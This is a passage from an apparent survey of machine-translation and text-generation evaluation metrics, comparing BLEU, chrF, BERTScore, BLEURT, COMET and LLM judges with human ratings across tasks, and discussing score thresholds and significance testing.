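A metric's agreement with raters depends on which translation systems are in the test, as the selected-systems experiment illustrates. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) examines one way this happens. Under MQM, raters mark accuracy errors, such as wrong or missing information, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar or unnatural phrasing. The total penalty adds the two, so the human ranking mostly follows whichever kind of error varies more among the systems.

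The invented penalties below show how much this can matter. A lower total is better.

| Test | System | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | C | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | E | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | F | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose one metric measures only accuracy and another only fluency. On test 1, the accuracy metric orders all three pairs of systems correctly and the fluency metric orders none correctly. On test 2, the results are reversed, although neither metric has changed.

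Shayegh and Kazemi describe the balance of a test with a single number:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

$\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the accuracy and fluency penalties across systems. β is 0.90 for test 1 and 0.14 for test 2. It is also provably the accuracy share of the average squared gaps between pairs of systems, so it is relevant to measures that compare pairs. In WMT's real data, the balance between accuracy and fluency differs a good deal between sets such as Hebrew–English from 2023 and Japanese–Chinese from 2024. Earlier, Shayegh and colleagues (2025) found that recent MQM sets have tended to favor metrics that reward accuracy.

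Researchers disagree about how to handle the imbalance. The 2025 work treated it as a bias and added artificial systems to the test to reduce it. Shayegh and Kazemi object that artificial systems don't resemble real ones and distort the results. They also argue that nobody knows the true mix of translation systems in the world, so a test's departure from it can't be measured. They would let the evaluator choose a β to suit the purpose, since a hospital might put accuracy first while a publisher of novels might care more about fluency.

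Their method gives each system a weight $w_k$, and each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. An algorithm finds the weights that produce the desired β and are closest to equal, meaning those with the smallest $\sum_k w_k^2$. Uneven weights make the test less informative. If two of ten systems get 30% of the weight each and the other eight get 5% each, the sum is 0.20, and the test is about as informative as one with 1/0.20, or five, equally weighted systems. Reweighting also can't produce every value of β. If every pair of systems differs mostly in accuracy, no weighting will make fluency dominate.

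This approach seems sensible where MQM ratings exist, but β can't be calculated for most of the 2025 ratings because they used ESA, which doesn't sort errors into categories. The problem may also affect the older results for NUBIA, whose perplexity features would probably help less on a test where the systems differ mainly in accuracy.

### Results from 2026

WMT met again in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026, and the organisers published new findings. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of their results, which are averages over eight language pairs that WMT (2026) had asked participants to prioritise. The pairs range from Czech–German to English–Northern Sámi.

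| Metric | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | Fine-tuned | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | N-gram | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | N-gram | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Fine-tuned | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | Embedding-based | 0.496 | 0.858 |

spBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did not use the references, scored far higher than the conventional metrics at both levels. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same as Gemini, at 0.735 and 0.920. LLM judges had done poorly at the segment level in 2025, but within a year this was no longer true.

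Part of this change may come from a new segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025). For each pair of translations of the same passage, it takes the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two metric scores. It then calculates Pearson's *r* between the human and metric differences over the whole test set. In 2026 the organisers applied it to translations that raters had seen together on one screen.

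The new measure penalizes a judge for giving round numbers much less than pairwise accuracy does. Suppose that raters score three translations of a passage 90, 88 and 40, and a judge scores them 90, 90 and 40. Pairwise accuracy is only 2/3, because the judge has a tie where the raters have a small difference. The differences between scores are 2, 50 and 48 for the raters and 0, 50 and 50 for the judge, so their correlation is 0.999. This seems fairer, because the judge missed only a trivial distinction. But the language models also improved between the two tests, and the published averages don't separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of the new measure.

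The ratings and references were also new. The raters used contrastive ESA, and the references were corrected or automatically selected machine translations. BERTScore's drop from 0.553 to 0.496 doesn't mean that it got worse, because the two numbers measure different things on different data, and only comparisons within one year are safe.

In 2026, BERTScore trailed chrF by 0.105 on segments, after a virtual tie the year before, and by 0.032 on systems. Machine-made references probably do not explain the gap, because poor references hurt BERTScore and chrF about equally in 2025. Northern Sámi may have contributed, since XLM-RoBERTa, the model behind BERTScore here, had no training data in that language. But COMET-22 uses the same model and did far better on segments. Another possibility is that BERTScore often ranks translations correctly without reflecting how much they differ in quality,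 which the new measure penalises and pairwise accuracy does not.

COMET-22 regained a narrow lead over chrF on segments but remained behind it on systems. chrF, which counts shared characters, has now ranked translation systems better than both COMET-22 and BERTScore for two years in a row. The 2022 advice to stop using n-gram metrics for translation no longer fits the results if the alternative is COMET-22 or BERTScore, but an LLM judge now agrees with human raters much better than any of these three metrics.

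## Agreement with human ratings in other kinds of text

The source text largely determines what a good translation must contain, but writers of captions, summaries and answers have more freedom, so a good candidate may have little in common with the reference.

### Image captions

In the BERTScore paper, Zhang and colleagues scored captions from 12 systems in the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge. Each image has about five reference captions. Each system's human rating is the percentage of its captions that people judged at least as good as one written by a person. The table gives Pearson's *r* between that percentage and each metric's score.

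| Metric | *r* |
|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | −0.11 |
| BLEU | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |
| METEOR | 0.61 |
| chrF++ | 0.70 |
| SPICE | 0.76 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.89 |
| BERTScore recall with idf | 0.92 |
| LEIC | 0.94 |

chrF++ is chrF with short word sequences added. SPICE was designed for captions and compares the objects and relations that a parser finds in them. LEIC also takes the image as input, and its developers trained it on COCO data.

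On image captions, only BERTScore's recall beat all the general-purpose metrics by a wide margin, although Zhang and colleagues claim this for BERTScore as a whole. F1, which they recommend for translation, did worse than METEOR and chrF++. Precision probably fails because a safe caption such as "a man standing outside" matches the references well but leaves out what makes the picture interesting. The comparison covers only 12 systems, so small differences mean little. Treating the systems as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.98 for the correlation of idf-weighted recall with human ratings, so its lead over plain recall could easily be luck.

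Kane and colleagues tested NUBIA on Flickr 8K, which has 5,822 rated pairs of an image and a caption. Three experts scored each pair from 1 (unrelated caption) to 4 (no errors). Kendall's tau with the average expert score was 0.47 for NUBIA, 0.45 for SPICE, 0.42 for METEOR and 0.32 for both BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L. NUBIA's aggregator was trained only on ratings of translations, so its features evidently transfer to captions to some extent.

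The candidate captions in Flickr 8K were all written by people and taken from elsewhere in the data set. The test therefore measures whether a metric can detect a caption that doesn't fit the picture, but gives little evidence of how well it judges the mistakes captioning systems make. NUBIA's lead over SPICE is also small. Kane and colleagues copied most of the rival scores from the SPICE paper, and when they recalculated BLEU-4 with smoothing, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.33.

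### Four qualities of a summary

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of summaries that 16 models wrote for 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Coherence: the sentences form a well-organised whole.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement.
- Fluency: the individual sentences are well written.
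- Relevance: the summary contains the important information and nothing superfluous.

The choice of raters mattered a great deal, because the experts' average scores barely correlated with the crowd workers'. For example, one summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The experts also didn't agree well with each other at first. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they reviewed their largest differences.

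Fabbri and colleagues compared the metrics with the experts' ratings only. They gave each metric 11 references per article and calculated Kendall's tau at the system level.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
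| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

For each quality, an n-gram metric has the highest tau. If two rankings of 16 systems are unrelated, tau will fall between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases. BERTScore F1 is above that range only for relevance, and most metrics' results for coherence could be due to chance. Poor results for coherence are unsurprising because these metrics match words or short sequences and don't check whether one sentence follows from another.

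Most of the models copied long passages from the article, which rarely introduces a false statement, so the high figures for consistency don't show that ROUGE-3 can check facts. Fabbri and colleagues also measured the length of the copied passages, which alone had a tau of 0.65 with consistency. Summary length had a tau of 0.43 with consistency. This may explain why BERTScore recall did so much better than precision, because a longer summary has more chances to match the reference's words.

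The references were also weak. The experts gave the original CNN and Daily Mail summaries 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, compared with 4.16 and 4.14 for a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. Many were bullet points joined into a paragraph, and some contained links or advertisements for other stories. A metric that rewards similarity to them can give a better summary a lower score, though the ten additional references probably reduced this problem.

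### Counting the facts in a summary

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, 2022) warns that free ratings of this kind can also reflect raters' preferences that don't depend on the article, and that language models tuned on human feedback may learn to satisfy those preferences. The paper introduced RoSE, a benchmark with 22,000 human annotations of summaries by 28 systems. It covers 2,500 documents, including 1,500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

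RoSE's annotators split each reference into short factual statements and check which of them appear in the candidate. *PreSumm* (2025) gives the score as

$$f(s, A) = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of statements in the reference and $A_s$ is the subset that the summary $s$ also contains. If the reference yields 12 statements and the candidate contains 9 of them, the score is 0.75. The CNN and Daily Mail references have about 11 statements each.

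RoSE's procedure is more objective than a rating from 1 to 5, but it measures only recall. A candidate's score doesn't fall if the writing is clumsy or if it adds a false statement. The candidate also gets no credit for an important fact that the reference omits. RoSE is therefore suited to testing metrics that measure how much of the reference the candidate covers.

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, report Spearman's rank correlation between several metrics and the human scores on RoSE's CNN and Daily Mail test set. The correlation was about 0.70 for chrF, compared with 0.63 for both BERTScore and BLEURT-20-D12 and 0.60 for ROUGE-1. METEOR's correlation depended heavily on the weight given to recall. With the same word matches, it was 0.71, the highest of all, when the setting strongly favored recall, but 0.40 when the setting favored precision.

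### Text from structured data

A program that turns database entries into sentences should express all the facts it is given and no others. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) describes a challenge in which 15 teams took part. The organisers wanted to know whether older or newer metrics agree better with human ratings.

For English, three crowd workers rated each text that the systems produced from 178 sets of facts. They used sliders from 0 to 100 for five criteria: whether the text covered all the facts, added no others, stated the facts correctly, was grammatical, and read naturally. The organisers identified 21 unreliable workers, who had submitted about a quarter of the English ratings, and replaced most of those ratings.

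The same five systems score highest on BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT on the full English test set of 1,779 inputs. The metrics agree less on the other systems, including four with similar BLEU scores.

| System | Type | BLEU | BERTScore F1 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGe 2020 | Rules | 0.406 | 0.943 | 0.47 |
| Huawei | Neural | 0.396 | 0.935 | 0.37 |
| UPC-POE | Neural | 0.391 | 0.929 | 0.37 |
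| Orange | Neural | 0.384 | 0.924 | 0.33 |

FORGe is a baseline that builds sentences from hand-written grammar rules. Castro Ferreira and colleagues expected raters to find its text less fluent but complete and correct, because such a system cannot invent facts. BLEU gives it nearly the same score as the three neural systems, while BLEURT scores it at least 0.10 higher than them. If FORGe was as accurate as they expected, BLEURT's larger gap is an improvement, because a wrong fact matters more than unusual wording in this task.

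Correlations with human ratings on three other data sets are low for every metric. In *DiffScore*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026) used descriptions generated from structured data for dialogue systems, which people had rated for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. Averaged over the nine combinations of data set and quality, Spearman's correlation was 0.05 for BLEU, 0.09 for ROUGE-1, 0.21 for BERTScore and 0.25 for G-Eval, an LLM judge that uses GPT-4. On one data set, BAGEL, BERTScore had a higher correlation than G-Eval for informativeness, 0.33 compared with 0.11.

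### True and false reference answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and finance. People answered 94% of them truthfully, compared with 58% for the best model at the time.

Similarity to one correct answer would be of little use here, because a false answer can differ from a true one by a single word. The benchmark therefore has a set of true reference answers, $T$, and a set of false ones, $F$, for each question. Its BLEURT score for an answer $a$ is the difference between the best match in each set:

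$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{t \in T} \mathrm{BLEURT}(t, a) - \max_{f \in F} \mathrm{BLEURT}(f, a)$$

A positive score counts as true. The subtraction helps because a trait that raises or lowers both similarities, such as an informal style, largely cancels out.

It doesn't solve the whole problem. Consider an invented question about what happens to swallowed chewing gum, with the true reference "It passes through your digestive system" and the false reference "It stays in your stomach for seven years". The candidate "It does not stay in your stomach for seven years" is true, but it contains seven of the false reference's eight words and only two of the true reference's six. With ROUGE-1 recall in place of BLEURT, the score would be 2/6 − 7/8, or about −0.54, and the candidate would count as false.

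BLEURT has a better chance because its training included signals about contradiction. It would still have to rate the candidate as more similar to the true reference, even though the two make different correct statements about the gum.

This difficulty grows with the number of acceptable answers. Suppose good answers to an open question fall into 20 equally common kinds, and the references cover three of them. Then 85% of good answers resemble no reference, and even a metric that measures similarity perfectly will give them low scores. More references help, but nobody can list every good travel plan or helpful piece of advice.

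Reference-based metrics work better when a question has one short factual answer. Eigler and colleagues tested them on CUS-QA, a set of questions that require local knowledge of Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine. On the Czech questions, correlation with human ratings reached 0.67 for chrF, 0.63 for BLEURT-20-D12 and 0.61 for BERTScore. On MOCHA, a collection of English reading-comprehension answers that people rated from 1 to 5, ROUGE-L and BERTScore both reached a correlation of 0.54.

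The results for these answers also depended on the BLEURT checkpoint. On MOCHA, the 24-layer checkpoint from 2020 had the highest correlation of any metric, 0.62, compared with 0.53 for BLEURT-20-D12. On CUS-QA's Czech questions in English translation, BLEURT-20-D12 had a higher correlation than the 24-layer checkpoint, 0.60 compared with 0.54, but the smallest checkpoint had the highest of the three, 0.61.

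### LLM judges beside the older metrics

LLM judges don't need a reference, which is their main advantage for open-ended text. For summaries, Lai and colleagues compared G-Eval with older metrics on SummEval. The table gives Spearman's correlation for individual summaries.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
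| BERTScore | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| G-Eval | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

BERTScore beats BLEU and ROUGE-1 on all four qualities. In the system-level results of Fabbri and colleagues, by contrast, ROUGE-1 beat BERTScore F1 on three of the four. G-Eval's correlation is more than twice BERTScore's for consistency and fluency, but barely higher for coherence. G-Eval used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so a current model would probably do better.

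Some other numbers in the same comparison look doubtful. On Newsroom, another set of news summaries, BLEU has a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of informativeness and ROUGE-1 has 0.11. Such a large gap is hard to believe because both metrics count shared words. The averages over all the summary data sets include Newsroom, so they are unreliable too.

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges with 48 existing metrics on five tasks. For each task, they picked the existing metric that agreed best with human ratings on one part of the data and tested it on another. The table gives Kendall's tau for that metric and for a judge based on Qwen3-32B, an open language model.

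| Task | Rated items | References | Best existing metric | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 360 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot replies | 20,324 | No | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | No | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Code suggestions | 5,204 | No | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Travel plans | 72 | No | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Only the simplification data has references, so for the other four tasks Ryan and colleagues could use only the 19 metrics that work without them. This excluded BERTScore, BLEURT and NUBIA. The judge was not always better than the best existing metric. It had almost no agreement with programmers' decisions to accept or reject code, and its result for travel plans is very uncertain (±0.19).

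BERTScore and BLEURT are still usable where good references exist, and they cost much less to run than a large LLM judge. But LLM judges already agree with human ratings more closely than BERTScore does on most qualities of summaries, and many newer tasks have no references.

### Whether the ranking carries over from translation

Eigler and colleagues ran the same metrics on several tasks, so their results can be compared more directly than those from separate papers. The table gives Spearman's correlation with human ratings of individual texts. The BERTScore figures are for the full-depth model in the language of the text.

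| Metric | English–Czech translation | RoSE summaries | MOCHA answers | CUS-QA answers, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| chrF | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| BLEURT-20-D12 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| COMET-22 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The metrics rank differently on other kinds of text than on translation. COMET-22 is the best of the six for translation but the worst for summaries, where BLEU is slightly ahead of it. chrF has the lowest figure for translation but the highest for summaries and for the Czech answers. The rank correlation between the translation and summary columns is −0.71, but this is only a rough guide because there are just six metrics and four of them are almost tied on translation.

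BLEURT and COMET, the two metrics trained on ratings of translations, clearly lead in translation and were also the best two for English–Icelandic in the same study. That training gives no consistent advantage on the other three tasks. BLEURT roughly ties with BERTScore on all three, while COMET beats BERTScore on MOCHA but does worse on the other two. Because RoSE rewards recall, part of the change in ranking comes from what people were asked to rate rather than from the kind of text.

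The best setting for a metric can change with the task. For English–Icelandic translation, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.37 when it matched sequences of up to four words instead of single words. For the Czech answers, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.34, probably because a correct answer of two or three words contains no four-word sequence to match.

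## What the scores show when two systems are nearly equal

Researchers and developers mostly compare systems of similar quality, such as a translation model before and after a small change. Their learned scores often differ only in the second or third decimal place. In the WebNLG+ results, three neural systems had BERTScores within 0.011 of one another, and two of them had the same BLEURT score. ASPIRO's four main set-ups all had the same NUBIA score.

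The gap between two systems under one metric is a poor guide to the gap under another. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) randomly picked six pairs of translation systems from WMT 2023 that were about one BLEU point apart. The table shows how far the system that raters preferred led under each metric, with all scores multiplied by 100. A negative number means the metric ranked the pair wrongly. "Default BLEURT" is Google's two-layer test model.

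| Pair | BLEU | chrF | Default BLEURT | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | −0.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

The BLEU gap is one point in all six pairs, but the BLEURT-20 gap ranges from −0.6 to 8.5. COMET-22 scores differ by less than one point in four of the pairs. Six pairs are too few to say which metric is more accurate, but they show that BLEU points can't be converted to BLEURT points at a fixed rate.

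### A narrow range of scores

BERTScore can vary little even when systems differ greatly. In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 32 system configurations on 900 pages from children's books. Each system received one page and a description of the next, and had to generate the next page's narration, picture and speech. BERTScore compared the generated narration with the original page, and three LLM judges rated the narration from 1 to 10. Across the systems, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale, while the judges' average ranged from 3.30 to 9.39.

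Even this overstates BERTScore's usual spread, because the highest and lowest scores each come from a single model. Without those two models, BERTScore ranges only from 0.868 to 0.882 on its own scale. The table shows six of the thirteen models that wrote narration.

| Model | BERTScore | LLM judges | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Omni | 0.908 | 6.23 | 143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.882 | 9.39 | 226 |
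| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.882 | 9.37 | 245 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.872 | 7.02 | 240 |
| Omni-Diffusion | 0.872 | 4.12 | 129 |
| AnyGPT | 0.802 | 3.30 | 381 |

InternVL3.5-4B and Omni-Diffusion have the same BERTScore, although the judges rated them almost three points apart. This is a more serious problem than the narrow range of scores, which is not a fault in itself because rescaling with a baseline would widen it without changing anything else.

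The judges may be wrong, however. The original pages average 107 characters, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much. Longer narration tended to get lower BERTScores (a correlation of −0.39) and slightly higher ratings from the judges (0.10). Hyeon and colleagues think the long versions fit the plain style of a children's book less well. If so, the lower BERTScores reflected a real fault that the judges mostly overlooked.

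Because its scores fall in a narrow range, BERTScore can also have much less influence on an average of several metrics than its nominal weight suggests. Hyeon and colleagues gave it one seventh of the weight in their total score, but it accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in that total. Removing it left the ranking of the 32 configurations almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.999.

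### How large a gap must be before raters agree

Kocmi and colleagues measured how often raters agree with a metric's ranking of two systems when the gap between the systems' scores has a given size. They used ToShip23, a private Microsoft collection with human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. For each gap size, they calculated pairwise accuracy on the 300 pairs whose gaps were closest to it. For a gap of 1 BLEU, for example, those pairs have gaps of about 0.9 to 1.1.

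The results form a jagged line, so they fitted a smooth curve to it for each metric:

$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

Here $x$ is the score difference and $f(x)$ is the estimated share of pairs on which raters agree with the metric. The parameter $\varphi_1$ is the upper limit that agreement approaches as $x$ grows, and $\varphi_2$ sets how quickly agreement approaches it. The table gives the score difference at which each metric reaches four levels of agreement, with all scores on a 100-point scale.

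| Agreement with raters | BLEU | chrF | Default BLEURT | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 2.11 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 3.43 | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 5.98 | 1.73 | 0.94 |

The thresholds imply that the maximum rate of agreement with raters, $\varphi_1$, is about 0.89 for BLEU and 0.98 for BLEURT-20, so BLEU never reaches 90%. Even with a very large BLEU lead, raters would prefer the lower-scoring system in roughly one pair in nine.

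On BLEURT-20's scale, the 80% threshold, the gap at which raters agree four times out of five, is only 0.0107. Averages of 0.7051 and 0.7149 differ by nearly that much, but both would appear as 0.71 in a paper that rounds to two decimals. For the default BLEURT model, the threshold is three times as large. Over all the pairs, that model's accuracy was 69.9%, slightly below BLEU's 70.3% and far below BLEURT-20's 78.6%.

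The data are not precise enough to support giving these thresholds to two decimals. In the original groups, before smoothing, BLEU needed a gap of about 3.5 points to reach 80% agreement, not 2.34. The curve also puts BLEU's agreement at about 44% when the gap is zero, where a coin toss would give 50%. The researchers chose this type of curve because it looked right and levels off, and it evidently fits BLEU only roughly.

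Agreement with human raters also fell over time. BLEURT-20's accuracy dropped from 82.1% for pairs rated between 2019 and 2021 to 69.8% for pairs rated in 2022 and 2023, and BLEU's dropped from 73.9% to 61.3%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the newer systems may be closer in quality, that the newer test sets cover harder subjects, or that a change in the rating procedure affected the raters. If the metrics did become less reliable at a given difference in scores, thresholds from the combined data are too low for recent systems. Almost none of the systems used large language models, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the thresholds today.

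To check the thresholds, the researchers applied them to 1,414 pairs from WMT 2022 and 2023. Predicted and actual accuracy rose together, though more closely for some metrics than for others. COMET-22, for instance, agreed with raters more often than its thresholds predicted.

### Related and unrelated systems

How well a score gap matches human judgments can depend on whether the two systems are related. Some pairs in ToShip23 consist of a baseline and an improved version from the same group, while others consist of systems that different teams built independently. Kocmi and colleagues found that a lead of 2 BLEU points matched raters' judgments about 90% of the time for a baseline and its improved version, but only about 55% of the time for independently built systems. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference, was much less sensitive to whether the systems were related.

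A likely reason is that related systems produce similar wording. If both often use synonyms that the reference lacks, BLEU underrates both by about the same amount, and the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If only one system does this, the error remains in the difference between their scores.

Kocmi and colleagues advise against ever using BLEU, chrF or spBLEU to compare unrelated systems. This is hard to reconcile with the WMT results of 2025 and 2026, in which chrF ranked systems from many different teams better than COMET-22 did. The conflict may arise partly because WMT's measure covers all pairs of systems, including many with large differences in quality. A metric can do well on those pairs and still be nearly useless for a 2-point gap. The advice is therefore better supported for small gaps than for all comparisons.

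### Paired significance tests

A gap may also be an accident of which sentences are in the test set. A significance test estimates how likely that is. The test should be paired, meaning that it compares the two systems' scores on the same sentences. Some sentences are hard for every system, and an unpaired test would count this shared difficulty as noise.

For metrics that average their sentence scores, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, a paired t-test is the simplest choice. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two systems' scores on sentence $i$, then

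$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of sentences. Suppose that two systems differ by 0.006 in BERTScore on 1,000 sentences and that $s_d$ is 0.04. The standard error is 0.0013 and $t$ is 4.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 across sentences, an unpaired test on the same data gives a $t$ of only 2.2.

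BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so it needs a different test, usually the bootstrap. A program draws sentences at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. It then calculates both systems' BLEU on that set and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If system A beats system B in 980 of the 1,000 sets, its lead is unlikely to depend on a few sentences that happen to favor it. The permutation test used in soft pairwise accuracy serves the same purpose.

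The result of any such test depends heavily on the number of sentences. In the example above, using 100 sentences instead of 1,000 would reduce $t$ to 1.5, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 sentences, a gap of 0.0006 would give the same $t$ of 4.7 as the gap of 0.006 did with 1,000. A large enough test set can therefore make a difference significant even if no reader would notice it. When Kocmi and colleagues drew test sets of different sizes for three pairs of real systems, the average gap hardly changed, but the p-value kept falling as the sets grew.

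A significance test also can't detect a metric's bias, which Wei and Jia found behind most of BERTScore's wrong decisions about pairs of systems.

Testing many systems also produces false positives. If a developer tries fifty variants that are no better than the baseline, on average 2.5 of them will appear significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Hyeon and colleagues dealt with this in their story benchmark, where 32 configurations form 496 pairs. They compared the total scores with a paired bootstrap over the 900 pages. Of the 31 pairs of neighbors in the ranking, 17 had a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero, but only 8 remained significant in an approximate test that corrected for the number of comparisons. The top two configurations scored 7.749 and 7.729, and the interval for their difference ran from −0.011 to 0.050, so their order is uncertain.

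### Two thresholds from WMT

For every pair of systems in the 2025 WMT results, Lavie and colleagues ran a bootstrap test on the metric's scores and a one-sided paired t-test on the human ratings. They then used isotonic regression to predict how likely each test is to give $p < 0.05$ for a given gap in metric scores. This method assumes only that the probability never falls as the gap grows.

The table shows the gap at which each curve reaches 80%, over the 14 language pairs with references. The scores are on each metric's own scale, so BERTScore and COMET-22 are not multiplied by 100.

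| Metric | Significant under the metric | Significant human preference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| BERTScore | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.0013 | 0.0078 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For every metric in the table, the gap between two systems' scores must be at least three times as large for a significant human preference to be probable as for a significant difference under the metric to be probable. For BERTScore, it must be almost five times as large. By the table's figures, a BLEU lead of 0.5, which a common rule of thumb treats as a real improvement, is too small even for significance under BLEU to be probable.

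Suppose a new translation system has an average BERTScore of 0.866 and the old one has 0.860. The gap of 0.006 is twice the first threshold, so a significance test on the BERTScores would probably find it significant. But the gap is less than half of the second threshold, so if people rated the two systems in an evaluation like WMT's, the chance that their ratings would show a statistically significant preference for the new one is below 80%.

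The new system may still be better, since raters might prefer it by a margin too small for their test to confirm. A developer could reasonably keep the change if it has no drawbacks, but would need human ratings to claim an improvement in quality. Lavie and colleagues themselves warn against using the thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

The second threshold is somewhat lenient because the researchers counted a metric's prediction as correct even when the raters preferred the other system, as long as the raters' preference was not significant. By this count, 87% to 94% of BERTScore's positive predictions were correct in cross-validation, which tests the curve on pairs it was not fitted to.

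### Why the thresholds don't transfer

Both studies give a threshold with an 80% figure, but the two percentages mean different things. The ToShip23 study counts raters as agreeing with a metric if their average ratings put the systems in the same order, however small the difference between those averages. The second WMT threshold is stricter because it requires the raters' preference to be statistically significant.

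Both studies used the same COMET-22 checkpoint, but its threshold on a 100-point scale is 0.56 in the first study and 1.7 in the second. The thresholds for BLEU are closer, at 2.34 and 3.0. The definition is probably not the only cause of these differences, since the studies also covered different languages, texts and translation systems. The number of ratings also matters. If WMT had collected ten times as many, smaller human preferences would have been significant, which would have lowered the thresholds for a significant human preference.

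A threshold also applies only to one version of a metric. WMT's BERTScore thresholds come from XLM-RoBERTa, so a gap of 0.014 may not mean the same with RoBERTa-large, the default for English. In the ToShip23 study, BLEURT's two checkpoints need score gaps of 1.07 and 3.43 to reach the same level of agreement.

Rescaling BERTScore multiplies the gap and the threshold by the same factor. With an illustrative baseline of 0.80, the gap grows from 0.006 to 0.03 and the threshold from 0.014 to 0.07. Comparing the rescaled gap with the original threshold would wrongly put the gap above it.

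### How one bad system can flatter a metric

A high correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee that a metric can separate close systems. In the first section's invented example, one very poor system raised Pearson's *r* to 0.99 although the metric ranked the three good systems in reverse. Mathur and colleagues looked for such outliers in the WMT results of 2019. They used the median instead of the mean, because a single extreme system shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation:

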